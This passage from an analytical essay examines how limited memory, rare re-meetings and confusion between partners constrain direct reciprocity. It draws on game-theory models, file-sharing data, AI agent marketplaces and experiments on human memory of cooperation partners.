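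The collapse at 120 players came well below the limit derived above, which would be several thousand partners with b seven times c and 1,000 rounds of giving and receiving. Timing probably explains much of the gap. In a network of 120, a player approached any particular peer about once in 119 rounds, so a defector could collect files for a long time from reciprocators that had no record of it. Meanwhile, other players were already copying its strategy because it scored well. The limit on n − 1 is therefore too high if agents adopt successful strategies faster than partners meet again.

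Feldman and colleagues then let players choose whom to ask. Each player kept a list of those that had given it files and a list of those it had given files to, and picked from one of the lists at random. Private histories now supported cooperation in populations of up to 1,000. The method failed when newcomers replaced too many players, because a player can't return to a partner that has left. Shared histories, in which everyone could see every transaction, produced nearly full cooperation at every population size and kept working until about 10% of players were leaving each round.

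In *One hop Reputations for Peer to Peer File Sharing Workloads*, Piatek, Isdal and colleagues (2008) measured how often users of a real network, BitTorrent, met again. BitTorrent divides a file into blocks, and the users downloading it form a swarm and exchange blocks. Each user's program uploads mainly to the users currently sending it data fastest, a loose form of Tit-for-Tat. Two users may trade many blocks this way, but the incentive ends when the download does, so users have little reason to keep sharing a file they already have.

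Remembering partners from one file to the next would rarely help, because few pairs of users meet again soon. Piatek and colleagues tracked 55,523 swarms during August 2007. Even if users never left a swarm once they had joined, more than 91.5% of pairs that shared one swarm would not have shared another that month. If users stayed for eight hours, the chance of a repeat would have been below 1%.

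If we take 8.5% as a rough value for δ, direct reciprocity between files would require a download to be worth about 12 times what the uploader gives up. At 1%, the ratio would have to be 100. A month of data misses some repeat meetings, which lowers the estimate, but assuming that nobody left raises it.

Another network, eDonkey, did store how much data each user had exchanged with every other user, but its downloads were still slow. Piatek and colleagues suspect that its users also met too rarely for the records to matter, although technical differences prevent a direct comparison with BitTorrent. They proposed letting users vouch for one another. Most pairs had never met, but 97% of users were linked, directly or through one intermediary, by way of the 2,000 most popular users. An uploader could therefore reward a stranger for helping someone the uploader knew.

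### How often AI agents return to the same partner

No one appears to have published a measurement of how often independent AI agents deal with the same counterparty again. Anthropic's Project Deal allows a rough estimate for one small market. Its 69 agents averaged about 5.4 deals each, so random pairing would have given a δ of about 0.07. At that rate, direct reciprocity would have required b to be nearly 14 times c. The agents did not choose partners at random, though, so the true δ may differ.

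Payment records cover far more transactions. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines x402, a protocol that lets agents pay for data and computing with digital currency. Each payment leaves a public record on a blockchain. On one blockchain, Solana, 95.44% of the 227,133 paying accounts sent at least 90% of their payments to a single recipient. Taken at face value, this suggests that the same pairs meet again and again, with δ close to 1.

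However, much of it may be bookkeeping between accounts under common control. A single source provided the first funds for 56.59% of the Solana accounts. On another blockchain, Base, where Ling and colleagues could trace payments in more detail, about 85% of 136.7 million payments went from an account to itself or stayed within a cluster of linked accounts. Some of those clusters may serve real customers, but we can't tell from their payments whether one independent agent chose to return to another.

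Conversation between agents is easier to observe than trade. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, only 3.3% of 1,151,825 directed links between agents were reciprocated, compared with 22% in an earlier study of Twitter. Agents mainly responded to whatever appeared in their feeds. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) also found low reciprocity in the site's first three and a half days, but could not confirm that every account was an autonomous agent. A returned comment is also a weaker form of reciprocity than a repeated deal, because the agents may have nothing at stake.

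Agents formed more lasting ties in a controlled setting. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, gave 50 agents persistent memories and let them decide whom to contact through public posts, private messages and group chats. They ran the same world ten times. The agents contacted many others at first and then focused on a few. From one hour to the next, 57% of pairs that were talking fell silent, and only 1.4% of silent pairs resumed. But after seven straight hours of contact, a pair had a nearly 90% chance of continuing for another hour.

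δ would also count pairs that resumed much later, so these hourly rates do not measure it. The number of lasting ties also varied with the underlying model, with agents running Gemini 3.8 Flash or GLM-4.5-Air keeping more regular partners than those running Qwen3.5, the main model in the study. The agents had no task and no payoffs, so they had no reason to cheat or to avoid cheats. Their behaviour suggests that AI agents can settle into repeated relationships without being told to, and such relationships would raise δ in a large market.

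## A memory with room for fewer partners than an agent has

The re-meeting limit would apply even to an agent that remembered everyone. Premise 3, that an agent can keep only so many records, adds a second limit. An agent may deal repeatedly with 200 partners but have room for records on only 50. The outcome then depends on how it treats the other 150.

### Forgetting as forced generosity

Suppose an agent with partner capacity m plays Tit-for-Tat. It stores the last move of each of the m partners it met most recently, and each new record replaces the oldest. It meets its n − 1 partners at random and cooperates with anyone it has forgotten, as it would with a newcomer. The next partner it meets is equally likely to hold any place in the order from most to least recently met, so the agent still has a record of that partner with probability m/(n − 1).

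Since forgetting a defection amounts to forgiving it, the agent's partners in effect face a player of Generous Tit-for-Tat with q = 1 − m/(n − 1). Putting this into the limit on forgiveness, q ≤ 1 − c/(δb), gives

n − 1 ≤ mδb/c.

If an agent keeps 50 records, b is three times c and δ is close to 1, cooperation is stable with up to 150 partners. The table shows why, using b = 3 and c = 1. A partner that always cooperates averages a payoff of 2 per meeting.

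| Partners | Chance that a record survives | Forced forgiveness (q) | Average for a partner that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 1.5 |
| 150 | 33% | 67% | 2 |
| 200 | 25% | 75% | 2.25 |
| 500 | 10% | 90% | 2.7 |

The agent needs records of only a fraction of its partners, at least c/(δb), which is a third here and would be a tenth if b were ten times c. The formula somewhat overstates this fraction when δ is well below 1, because partners that return tend to do so soon, while the agent still has their records.

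*Individual memory and the emergence of cooperation* (Moreira, Vukov and colleagues, 2013) reports the same pattern in an evolutionary model of primate groups, where each individual can remember the last action of m group members. Raising m allowed cooperation in larger groups, and harsher dilemmas required a higher m. The critical group size also depended heavily on the strength of natural selection, which the formula leaves out.

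Deliberate forgiveness uses up the same allowance as forgetting, so an agent at its limit of 150 partners has no room to forgive deliberately. If it forgives a fifth of the defections it remembers, to keep accidents from setting off repeated retaliation, its limit drops to 120 partners.

### What to do about a forgotten partner

The agent could instead defect against everyone it has forgotten. Defectors would then get nothing from it, but the limit would stay at 150. A partner has a reason to cooperate only if the agent treats cooperators better than defectors, and the agent can do that only when it remembers what the partner did. Under the friendly default, a partner that cooperated receives b for certain next time, and one that defected receives it with probability 1 − m/(n − 1). Under the hostile default, a partner that cooperated receives b with probability m/(n − 1), and one that defected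 never does. Under either default, cooperating raises the partner's chance of receiving b by m/(n − 1).

The hostile default also undermines cooperation between reciprocators. An agent can't tell a newcomer from a forgotten partner, so two agents with this default would never begin to cooperate. Even if both cooperated at their first meeting, agents that can keep records of only 50 of their 150 partners would each cooperate with probability 1/3 at the second meeting and 1/9 at the third.

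Choosing what to record helps more. An agent that cooperates with strangers gains nothing from recording a cooperator, since it would cooperate with that partner anyway. If it records only defectors, the number of defectors replaces n − 1 in the formula. Fifty records are then enough for 150 defectors, however many cooperators there are, so the agent can have 1,500 partners if one in ten defects.

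This protection is less secure than the fixed limit suggests. Below 150 defectors, defection brings no advantage and should become rarer. Above 150, each additional defector pushes another partner's record off the list, so defection becomes more advantageous and more agents have reason to defect. Accidental defections also take up space. If 5% of the 1,350 cooperators defected by accident at their last meeting, nearly 220 partners would be competing for the 50 places.

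Çetin and Bingol (2014), in *Iterated Prisoners Dilemma with limited attention*, compared rules for deciding whom to forget. Each of their 100 simulated players either always cooperated or always defected, and refused to play with anyone it remembered as a defector. A player earned 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector.

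Suppose half of the players are defectors and each pair is matched five times on average. By the paper's formulas, a cooperator earns 750 points regardless of memory, because it gets nothing from a defector whether it plays or refuses. A defector earns 1,500 if nobody remembers anything and about 300 if everybody remembers everyone. Cooperators earn as much as defectors at some memory capacity between these extremes. In the paper, that capacity depended on the share of defectors and the rule for forgetting. It was lowest when players forgot only cooperators and highest when they forgot only defectors.

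Volstorf and colleagues suggest a method for people, which is to remember the rarer type and infer the other. In this model, forgetting whichever type was in the majority did worse than always forgetting cooperators. But the players kept playing with strangers even when most strangers were defectors, so a list of the few cooperators never changed what they did. Remembering the rarer type can work only if an agent with a list of cooperators also treats everyone missing from it as a probable cheat.

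Cox, Sluckin and Steele (1999), in *Effects of group size and memory on the evolution of cooperation*, found that cooperation could be stable in very large groups if players could draw on several past rounds and refuse partners. They noted that this would require individuals to store and process more information.

### A simulation with a limited list of cheats

Hižak, Gotal Dmitrović and Čubrilo (2018), in *The role of memory in transition from direct to indirect reciprocity*, reached the opposite conclusion, that direct reciprocity fails above a certain group size. In their simulation, half of the agents always defected and half played a forgetful form of Tit-for-Tat. The agents wandered at random over a surface without edges. When two came close enough, they played one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, turned away and moved on.

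Each Tit-for-Tat agent kept a list with one entry, initially "false", for every member of the population. If agent 3 cheated it, the agent changed the third entry to "true" and defected the next time the two met. With a perfect list, Tit-for-Tat agents start behind the defectors, because each defector can cheat each of them once, but they overtake the defectors later.

The researchers then restricted the list in three ways:

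- Capacity. An agent could have at most m entries marked "true". Once it had m, another defector could cheat it, but the agent could not record the fact.
- Forgetting. In every tick, the simulation's unit of time, each "true" entry had a small chance of reverting to "false". In the main runs, half of the entries would be lost in 800 ticks, which works out at a chance of about 0.09% per tick.
- Cost. At every encounter the agent paid k for each place in its memory, with k = 0.005. An agent with 50 places paid 0.25 per encounter, even if most of the places were empty.

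Hižak and colleagues measured how long the Tit-for-Tat agents took to catch up with the defectors. For a given group size, this time fell and then rose as memory capacity increased. Agents with too little capacity could not remember enough defectors, and agents with too much lost more payoff to memory than it saved them. The best capacity grew almost linearly with group size, with a correlation of 0.9943.

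Even at the best memory capacity, larger groups took longer, and the time rose faster as group size increased. After more than 200 runs, the researchers concluded that the time would become infinite at about 160 agents, and that direct reciprocity could not maintain cooperation in a larger group with any amount of memory.

### Where a limit near 160 could come from

Their curves cover groups of 40 to 140, so the figure of 160 is an extrapolation. To see what it depends on, let f be the share of defectors that a Tit-for-Tat agent has on its list, and use the illustrative payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 again.

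Half of a Tit-for-Tat agent's encounters are with its own kind and earn 3. The other half are with defectors and earn 1 if the defector is on the list and 0 if not. After paying for memory, the agent averages 1.5 + 0.5f − km per encounter. A defector earns 1 from other defectors and from agents that have listed it, and 5 from agents that have not, for an average of 3 − 2f. The Tit-for-Tat agent does at least as well when

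f ≥ 0.6 + 0.4km.

So even if memory didn't reduce its payoff, it would have to know 60% of the defectors. With 50 places and the simulation's payoff deduction for memory, it would have to know 70%.

If agents never forget, an agent in a group of n can list all n/2 defectors with n/2 places. Setting f = 1 and m = n/2 in the condition gives n ≤ 2/k, which is 400 at k = 0.005. Fewer places do not help, because the agent then misses defectors faster than it saves on memory. Without forgetting, the condition would therefore allow groups far larger than 160.

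Forgetting accounts for the rest. If an agent has r encounters per tick, it meets any particular defector about r/n times per tick, and it loses each entry at a rate p. The list settles where gains and losses balance, at

f = 1/(1 + pn/r).

In a larger group, an agent waits longer before a forgotten cheat cheats it again, so it knows a smaller share of them. If it pays only for the places it fills on average, the two conditions together give

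n ≤ 2/(k + 3p/r).

At a meeting rate of 0.35, or about one encounter every three ticks, the limit would be 161. The next table uses the same rate but different values for the other two numbers.

| Cost per place (k) | Half-life of an entry | Largest group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 800 ticks | 115 |
| 0.005 | 800 ticks | 161 |
| 0.005 | 1,600 ticks | 230 |
| 0.005 | no forgetting | 400 |
| 0.001 | 800 ticks | 237 |
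| 0.001 | no forgetting | 2,000 |
| 0 | 800 ticks | 269 |
| 0 | no forgetting | no limit |

The same reasoning explains the U-shaped curves. With these illustrative numbers, Tit-for-Tat agents in a group of 40 eventually overtake the defectors with any capacity from about 13 to about 155 places. In a group of 100, the workable range is about 35 to 100, and in a group of 140 it is about 52 to 71. The range disappears at about 150 agents, slightly below the 161 that the formula gives, because the number of entries on a list fluctuates and an agent needs a few spare places. As the range narrows, even the best capacity gives Tit-for-Tat agents only a slim advantage, so they take longer to overtake the defectors.

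The model does produce a limit of this sort, but the limit depends on the resources memory is assumed to require and the rate of forgetting. It would be far higher for an agent whose records required almost no resources and did not decay. What resources software needs to keep records is a separate, practical question.

### What else the simulation held fixed

Hižak and colleagues enlarged the world in proportion to the number of agents, which kept each agent's rate of encounters the same but spread those encounters over more partners in larger groups. A pair in a group of 140 met 28% as often as a pair in a group of 40. Agents in larger groups therefore had both more partners to remember and longer gaps between meetings with each. If the world had stayed at the size that gave 40 agents 0.35 encounters per tick, the calculation above would put the ceiling at about 340 instead of 161.

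The population also never changed, so half of the agents were defectors throughout, no matter how badly they did. The share of defectors greatly affects how much an agent has to remember. With one defector in ten, the ceiling without forgetting rises from 400 to 3,600. The Tit-for-Tat agents' task would have become easier over time if defectors had dwindled as they fell behind, and harder if defectors had gained. Hižak and colleagues recognised the omission and guessed that reproduction would lower the critical size, since newborn agents are new names to learn.

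Tit-for-Tat agents never defected against one another by accident, so every agent on a list was a real defector, and the only drawback of a long list was the memory it required.

### Memory in a population that reproduces

*The Dose of the Threat Makes the Resistance for Cooperation* (Çetin and Bingol, 2016) dropped both of these simplifications. Each of its 100 agents inherited a limit on how many partners it could remember and a fixed probability of defecting. Agents were matched at random and could refuse to play. An agent refused any partner that had defected in at least half of the rounds it remembered playing with that partner. When its memory was full, it forgot cooperators first. Each pair was matched 30 times per generation on average, and agents with higher scores left more offspring. 5% of offspring had a random change in their memory limit or their probability of defecting.

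With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, memory capacity shrank over the generations even though the model deducted no points for memory. Once capacity was low enough, defectors took over. Memory was a handicap for two reasons. Two defectors that refused each other gave up the 1 point each would have earned from playing. And an agent that cooperated most of the time might happen to defect in its first round or two with a partner, who then refused to play with it again. Agents with larger memories cut themselves off from more good partners in this way.

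Agents evolved larger memories when being cheated did them serious harm. In one run, an agent lost 7 points when it cooperated with a defector and 6 when both defected, and earned 4 when both cooperated. Cooperators with large memories drove out the defectors within about 20 generations. Memory capacity then fell because few defectors were left to avoid, and defectors returned at about generation 50. The cycle repeated until about generation 150, when too few agents with large memories remained to resist the defectors. Across many payoffs, capacity went from its lowest values to its highest as soon as mutual defection lost agents points instead of earning them. Cooperation disappeared, even with large memories, when the gain from defecting was more than half of the highest payoff.

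These results are evidence that agents won't always acquire the memory capacity their group requires. Extra capacity is useful only while there are cheats to record, and it can be lost when there are few. Larger memories evolved only when cheats were a threat, so the guess that reproduction would favor them was only partly right. A developer who sets an agent's capacity by hand can leave spare places in its memory, which evolution did not do here.

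Other models also favour memories of moderate size. In *Evolving cooperation* (1996), strategies evolved a significant but limited ability to tell individuals apart. When this ability was instead fixed at a substantial level, cooperation stayed high even if pairs stayed together only briefly. Horváth, Kovářík and Mengel (2012), in *Limited memory can be beneficial for the evolution of cooperation*, placed agents on a network and let each use only its most recent interactions. Very short memories prevented cooperation, memories of about five to ten periods could produce largely cooperative societies, and longer ones reduced cooperation again.

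### Lists that agents share

To get past this limit, Hižak and colleagues let agents gossip. When two gossiping agents met, each marked as a cheat anyone the other had marked. An agent could therefore learn about a defector without being cheated by it, and could recover a forgotten entry from an agent that still had it. Even with a higher penalty on memory (k = 0.008), gossiping agents caught up with the defectors four times as fast as agents without gossip in small groups, and forty times as fast in large ones.

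The larger figure is partly due to the comparison, because agents without gossip take extremely long near their own limit, and any method that still works there will look far faster. The setting was also ideal for gossip, since only Tit-for-Tat agents exchanged lists, they copied them accurately, and the lists contained no mistakes. Under the rule they used, a wrong entry would have spread as easily as a correct one.

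Gossip of this kind fills an agent's list sooner and restores what the agent forgets, but the agent still needs a place in its own memory for every cheat. With the illustrative payoffs, the burden of keeping those places would alone limit the group to 2/k agents, which is 250 at k = 0.008, compared with 161 in the calculation without gossip. Removing this limit would require agents to look up records that they do not each have to keep.

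### When most dealings are with a few partners

All the limits so far assume that agents meet at random, and this assumption matters a lot for memory. Suppose the agent in the last section, which had 500 possible partners but gave 80% of its business to ten regulars, keeps records of the 20 partners it met most recently. If it met partners at random, it would recognise one 4% of the time. With its actual pattern of business, it would recognise a regular about 97% of the time, because it seldom meets enough occasional partners between two dealings with the same regular to push out that regular's record. The agent mainly forgets partners who come back too rarely for reciprocity to have worked anyway.

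In *Social contact patterns can buffer costs of forgetting* (2018), Stevens, Woike and colleagues tested the effect in an evolving population of 90 agents with nine strategies among them. Each agent had ten partners and 100 interactions per generation, and its chance of remembering an encounter fell with each later encounter. In one condition, each agent met every partner ten times. In another, modelled on measured human contacts, it met one partner 33 times, the next 23 times, and so on down to two partners it met once each.

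Cooperation reached 98% when agents forgot nothing and fell as they forgot more, but it fell less when contacts were uneven. It was up to 53 percentage points higher with uneven contacts than with even ones when an agent that had forgotten its last encounter with a partner relied on an earlier one. Stevens and colleagues then used this milder kind of forgetting, at rates measured in people, and lengthened the gaps between meetings to match a network of 150 partners. Cooperation stayed high when contacts were strongly uneven and dropped much more steeply when they were even. They lengthened the gaps with filler interactions that had no partners or payoffs, so they tested the effect of longer delays between meetings, not of 140 more partners who might cheat.

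### The comparison with Dunbar's number

Hižak and colleagues saw support for their model in the work of the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who found that primates with a relatively larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain, live in larger groups. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* reports that extending this trend to humans gave a group size of 148, with a 95% interval of 100 to 230. Rounded to 150, this became known as Dunbar's number, which is close to 160.

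Data on human networks offer some support for Dunbar's figure. *Structure and function in human and primate social networks* collects estimates from Christmas card lists, phone records, wedding guest lists and similar sources. The estimates range from 78 to 250 and average about 154.

The extrapolation from primates is much weaker. *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed* (Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind, 2021) repeated it with newer data and several statistical methods. One family of methods gave average human group sizes of 69 to 109, with 95% intervals running from about 4 to 520. Another gave 16 to 42, with intervals running from 2 to 336. Lindenfors and colleagues concluded that naming any single number was futile. They also pointed out that such estimates, including Dunbar's original, are averages and not upper limits. The 160 in the simulation, however, is meant as a maximum.

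Even if 150 were exactly right, memory would not be the only possible explanation. West, Massari and colleagues (2020), with Dunbar as a co-author, obtained the number in *Relating size and functionality in human social networks through complexity* from network models in which information exchange is most efficient at about that size. *A theory of discrete hierarchies as optimal cost-adjusted productivity organisations* derives a best group size from the cost of communication, which grows roughly with the square of the number of members while output grows more slowly. Its model does not require members to remember who cheated. *Reflecting on Dunbar's numbers* lists time, social motivation and cognitive ability alongside memory as limits on human networks.

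The close fit between capacity and group size in the simulation is weak evidence as well. Half of every group were defectors, so a group twice as large had twice as many defectors to remember, and the best capacity was almost bound to grow too. The two numbers are also counts of different things. Dunbar's number is a count of the people with whom someone has a stable relationship. By the calculation above, a Tit-for-Tat agent in a group of 160 would keep a list of about 57 cheats and no record of a relationship with anyone.

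A list of that length would not strain a primate's memory. *Reciprocity* cites experiments in which baboons, after long training, memorised at least 3,500 to 5,000 associations, and pigeons 800 to 1,200. Nobody knows how many partners an animal can label in this way, and partners, unlike laboratory pictures, might change their behaviour from one encounter to the next. But if reciprocity needs only a simple label for each partner, limited memory for labels is unlikely to be why human networks stop at around 150 people.

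## Forgetting partners and confusing one with another

A fixed label for each partner may be easy to store, but an agent playing Tit-for-Tat must update its record of a partner after every meeting. According to premise 4, defectors gain when agents lose these records or mix them up. Experiments with people give an idea of how often this happens, and models show how often it can happen before cooperation breaks down.

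### How well people remember a partner's last move

Stevens, Volstorf and colleagues (2011), in *Forgetting constrains the emergence of cooperative decision strategies*, tested whether people can remember each partner's last action, as Tit-for-Tat requires. They showed 216 participants the names and photographs of 5, 10 or 15 simulated partners, each with an action such as "Ulrich cooperates". The partners then reappeared in random order. Each time, the participant had to recall the partner's last action, earned five cents for a correct answer, and saw the partner's new action.

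Participants were wrong 9.5% of the time with five partners, 22.5% with ten and 24% with fifteen. Guessing would be wrong half the time, so people with ten or more partners did about as well as if they had known the answer on half the trials and guessed on the rest. Other partners interfered with memory, and errors roughly doubled when even one appeared between two meetings with the same partner. The number of earlier meetings with that partner made no difference. The researchers' fitted curve would put the error rate above a third with 150 partners, but that is far beyond the fifteen they tested.

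They then gave this forgetting curve to simulated agents, which each followed one of nine strategies and played ten rounds with each of ten partners. The always-defect strategy took over the population in 83% of runs, and only 6.2% of final moves were cooperative. Even with the milder curve from the five-partner group, cooperation was only 12.8%.

Each memory error in this simulation reversed the partner's last move, which is worse than forgetting it, because the agent punished some cooperators as well as sparing some defectors. If a Tit-for-Tat player makes such errors with probability e, a partner that cooperates receives cooperation next time with probability 1 − e, and one that defects receives it with probability e. At e = 0.24 the difference is 52 percentage points, so with b = 3 and c = 1 cooperating is worthwhile if δ is at least 0.64. The errors do more damage between reciprocators.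 Two Tit-for-Tat players who misremember at a steady rate drift towards cooperating only half the time, because each error starts a run of retaliation that ends only when another error cancels it.

An agent that knows it has forgotten can treat the partner as a newcomer, which amounts to forced generosity, or rely on an older memory. In later simulations, Stevens and colleagues compared agents that guessed when they forgot with agents that used the most recent meeting they could recall. Cooperation averaged 17% among the agents that guessed and 62% among those that used an older memory.

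The memory test was hard partly because partners acted at random, so their character did not help participants predict what they did. The test may also have failed to engage any skill people have for spotting cheats. *Is Cooperative Memory Special?* tested this second possibility by repeating the task with ten partners. In one version, participants lost money if they forgot a defection. In another, they had to remember whether each partner had read a newspaper that morning. Neither change affected accuracy, though technical problems had cut the sample to 48. Participants with larger social networks remembered more, perhaps because a good memory helps people keep friends or because having many friends exercises the memory.

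### Remembering what a partner is like

People remember partners much better when those partners behave consistently. Volstorf and colleagues had participants play ten rounds with each of 20 computer partners, some of which always defected while the rest played Tit-for-Tat. Participants took a surprise memory test about ten minutes later and another after a week. The analysis covered 99 people and excluded 27 who had cooperated so rarely that they could hardly have told the two types apart.

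These participants recognised 99% of their partners after ten minutes and 98% after a week, and mistook fewer than 1% of strangers for partners. Their cooperation with the Tit-for-Tat players rose from 41% in the first round to 71% in the tenth. When they played again a week later, it began at 73%.

The study's main finding was that people remember the rarer type better, whether cooperators or defectors. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it depends on the correction for guessing. When a fifth of the partners were defectors, someone who labelled every partner correctly would score 100 − 20 = 80 for defectors and 100 − 80 = 20 for cooperators. Perfect memory for both types would therefore count as better memory for the rarer one. Volstorf and colleagues could not apply an alternative statistical model because their participants made too few recognition errors, but they cite earlier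 work that found the effect with that model.

There is little evidence that people remember cheats better than cooperators. Participants in the 2011 experiment recalled cooperation and defection equally well. In a trust game with only four partners, *Social versus nonsocial visual cues of trustworthiness uniquely influence trust related behavior* found that people were slightly better at recognizing partners that reciprocated often than partners that seldom did.

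So people can keep at least 20 partners in mind if a stable impression of each is enough. Such an impression also survives an occasional accidental defection. But it may change slowly, which would let a partner with a good record cheat several times before the impression turns bad.

### Why forgetful people can cooperate more

In *A neurocognitive mechanism for increased cooperation during group formation* (Zajkowski, Badman and colleagues, 2024), people cooperated more as they acquired more partners, the opposite of what we should see if lost records undermine cooperation. The 83 participants each played 180 rounds of a donation game in which the benefit b was twice the cost c. They had up to about five partners at a time and met one of them in each round. New partners joined every so often, and either side could sometimes end the relationship. Participants thought they were playing the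 other people in the session, but all the partners were computer programs.

Overall, participants cooperated in 57% of rounds and copied their partner's previous move in 70%. As their groups grew, they cooperated more and copied less.

Zajkowski and colleagues compared several explanations by fitting models to each participant's choices. In the model that fitted best, a participant weighed a remembered last move against a personal default, a general leaning towards cooperation or defection. The memory lost about a third of its strength each round, so almost nothing remained after ten. In a larger group, more rounds passed between meetings with the same partner, so the default counted for more. Most people's default was to cooperate. A model with perfect memory fitted far worse, and adding a direct effect of group size did not improve the fit.

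This contradicts premise 4 if the premise is read as saying that forgetting always lowers cooperation. The effect of forgetting depends on what people do when they cannot remember. The 23 participants who defected more often than they cooperated became even less cooperative as the gap since the last meeting grew.

The experiment supports the core of the premise, which is about what defectors earn. When participants copied their partners less, they gave those partners less reason to cooperate, even though they became kinder on average. The programs tended to return the treatment they received, apart from some programmed mood swings, and none sought out forgetful people to exploit. Real partners who noticed the pattern could have defected more and lost little.

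The mechanism is somewhat uncertain, because the researchers never tested memory directly and one result fits their account poorly. If longer gaps pushed people towards their defaults, most participants should have cooperated more after a long gap, yet average cooperation fell slightly. The best-fitting model also assumed that each participant kept a running estimate of how cooperative each partner was, and that this estimate did not fade. Participants may therefore have kept a general impression of their partners even after forgetting the last move.

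### When one partner's record replaces another's

Forgetting leaves an agent with no record of a partner's conduct, whereas crosstalk makes it act on another partner's conduct. In the model from *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*, each player keeps a separate state, C or D, for every partner, which determines its next move towards that partner. Before each interaction, with probability γ, the player instead uses the state left by its previous interaction.

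The substitution of one partner's state for another's could come from a lapse of memory, a software agent filing a transaction under the wrong name, or a deliberate habit of passing on the treatment one receives. The long-run results are the same in each case, and they also hold if the substituted state comes from a randomly chosen partner instead of the previous one.

A single Always-defect player eventually destroys cooperation in any population of Tit-for-Tat players with crosstalk, however small γ is. The defector keeps defecting, and crosstalk spreads its defections into relationships between Tit-for-Tat players. After the first round, these players only copy earlier moves, so they never add new cooperation to replace what is lost. Without crosstalk, the defections would stay within the defector's own relationships.

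Generous Tit-for-Tat does add new cooperation, because a player who forgives a defection cooperates where a Tit-for-Tat player would defect. The paper's main example has 15 Generous Tit-for-Tat players and one defector, with q = 1/3, b = 3 and c = 1. The table gives the long-run results from the paper's equations when every player meets every other.

| Crosstalk rate (γ) | Cooperation between cooperators | Cooperation the defector receives | Cooperators' average payoff | Defector's average payoff |
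|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 33% | 1.84 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 97% | 45% | 1.79 | 1.36 |
| 0.41 | 95% | 58% | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 0.6 | 93% | 68% | 1.68 | 2.04 |

The defector catches up at γ = 0.41. By then, cooperation among the other players has barely fallen, but they now often mistake the defector for the cooperative partner they met just before, and so treat it far better than they intend to.

If the 16 players stand in a circle and each meets only its two neighbours, cooperators stay ahead up to γ = 0.85, compared with 0.41 when everyone meets everyone. Most of the difference arises because the previous partner on a circle is also the current partner half of the time, and then the substitution does no harm. Real mix-ups therefore occur in about 43% of interactions on the circle at γ = 0.85, and in about 38% in the other setting at γ = 0.41. Cooperators can withstand a similar rate of real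 mix-ups in both settings, but players with more partners reach that rate at a lower γ.

### How much forgiveness crosstalk allows

Crosstalk uses up some of the room for forgiveness. In a large population in which almost everyone cooperates, a defection can affect the partner's next move only if the partner consults the right record, which has probability 1 − γ. The earlier limit on forgiveness, q ≤ 1 − c/(δb), therefore becomes

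q ≤ 1 − c/(δ(1 − γ)b).

With b = 3, c = 1 and δ close to 1, the most forgiveness a player can safely show falls from 67% without crosstalk to 44% at γ = 0.4, 17% at γ = 0.6 and zero at γ = 2/3.

A player also needs some forgiveness to stop defections from spreading, but forgiveness lets the defector earn more. Solving the paper's equations for the group of 16 in which everyone meets shows that the value of q that puts cooperators furthest ahead of the defector is zero without crosstalk, about 8% at γ = 0.3 and about 6% at γ = 0.5. A little forgiveness contains the damage when crosstalk is low, but at high rates defections spread anyway, and the players do better to be stricter so that the defector earns less. Above about γ = 0.6, no value of q keeps cooperators ahead.

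If all players are generous and one defects by accident, rather than persistently, crosstalk speeds the group's return to full cooperation, because players update their states more often and each update gives them another chance to forgive.

The paper also let strategies evolve among 16 players, with b = 10c and γ = 0.5. Cooperative strategies evolved when the players were arranged on a circle or a square grid, but not when every player met every other player.

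The number of partners does not appear in the formula for a large population. With q = 1/3, γ can be as high as 0.5, whether an agent has 100 partners or 10,000. The limit on γ is lower in the group of 16 because a single defector there accounts for a fifteenth of everyone else's dealings and reduces what they earn. Crosstalk therefore limits the number of partners only if having more partners makes mix-ups more frequent. γ is a fixed input to the model, so the model can't show whether it does. In the Berlin memory test, errors rose sharply from five to ten partners but hardly at all from ten to fifteen.

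### Playing two games at once

*Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* (Rossetti, Hauser and Hilbe, 2025) gives some idea of how much crosstalk people show when they have little to remember. In its experiment, 316 students in the UK were assigned to one of three arrangements: a single repeated game, two games at once with the same partner, or two games at once with a different partner in each. A player could give up 2 points so that the partner received 4 in the "high" game or 3 in the "low" game. Each game lasted at least 20 rounds.

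| Arrangement | Cooperation in the high game | Cooperation in the low game |
|---|---|---|
| One game only | 78.6% | 70.3% |
| Two games, same partner | 60.5% | 54.0% |
| Two games, different partners | 62.4% | 52.2% |

Students cooperated less when they had two games to play. Most of the drop had already appeared in the first round, before there was anything to confuse, so confusion between partners can't explain that part of it.

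Students with two partners also treated them largely separately. In the high game, they cooperated 85.8% of the time after both partners had cooperated, and 84.2% of the time if only the partner in that game had. The other partner's behaviour mattered more after the partner in that game had defected. Students then cooperated 30% of the time if the other partner had cooperated, and 20.5% if neither had. Across both games, the other partner's behaviour had about a tenth as much influence as the current partner's, which corresponds to a γ of roughly 0.09. This may be too high, since a generally cooperative student would draw cooperation from both partners and seem to be responding to each. The estimate is far below the 0.41 that let the defector catch up in the group of 16, but these students had only two partners.

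Rossetti and colleagues also modelled players who sometimes swap their memories of the two games. A swap matters only if the player was treated differently in the two games. In simulations, swaps slightly reduced cooperation when the games were with different partners. They increased cooperation when both games were with the same partner, because players learned to cooperate only if the partner had cooperated in both games, a rule that swaps don't affect.

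That rule is an example of linking, in which a player responds to a defection in one game by defecting in others too. Linking lets a player threaten a larger punishment, and Basak and Sengupta (2024) found in *Evolution of cooperation in multichannel games on multiplex networks* that it can raise cooperation across a network. But the gain depended on players having mostly the same partners in each game and making few memory errors. The students who played two games with the same partner did link them, but still cooperated less than those who played only one game.

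### One record for everybody

An agent could also keep a single state for all its partners instead of separate records. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a community can sustain cooperation this way, even if its members know only their own experience. Each agent cooperates with everyone until someone defects in one of its interactions, and from then on it defects against everyone. The agent needs one bit of memory however many partners it has, and it does not need to recognise any of them.

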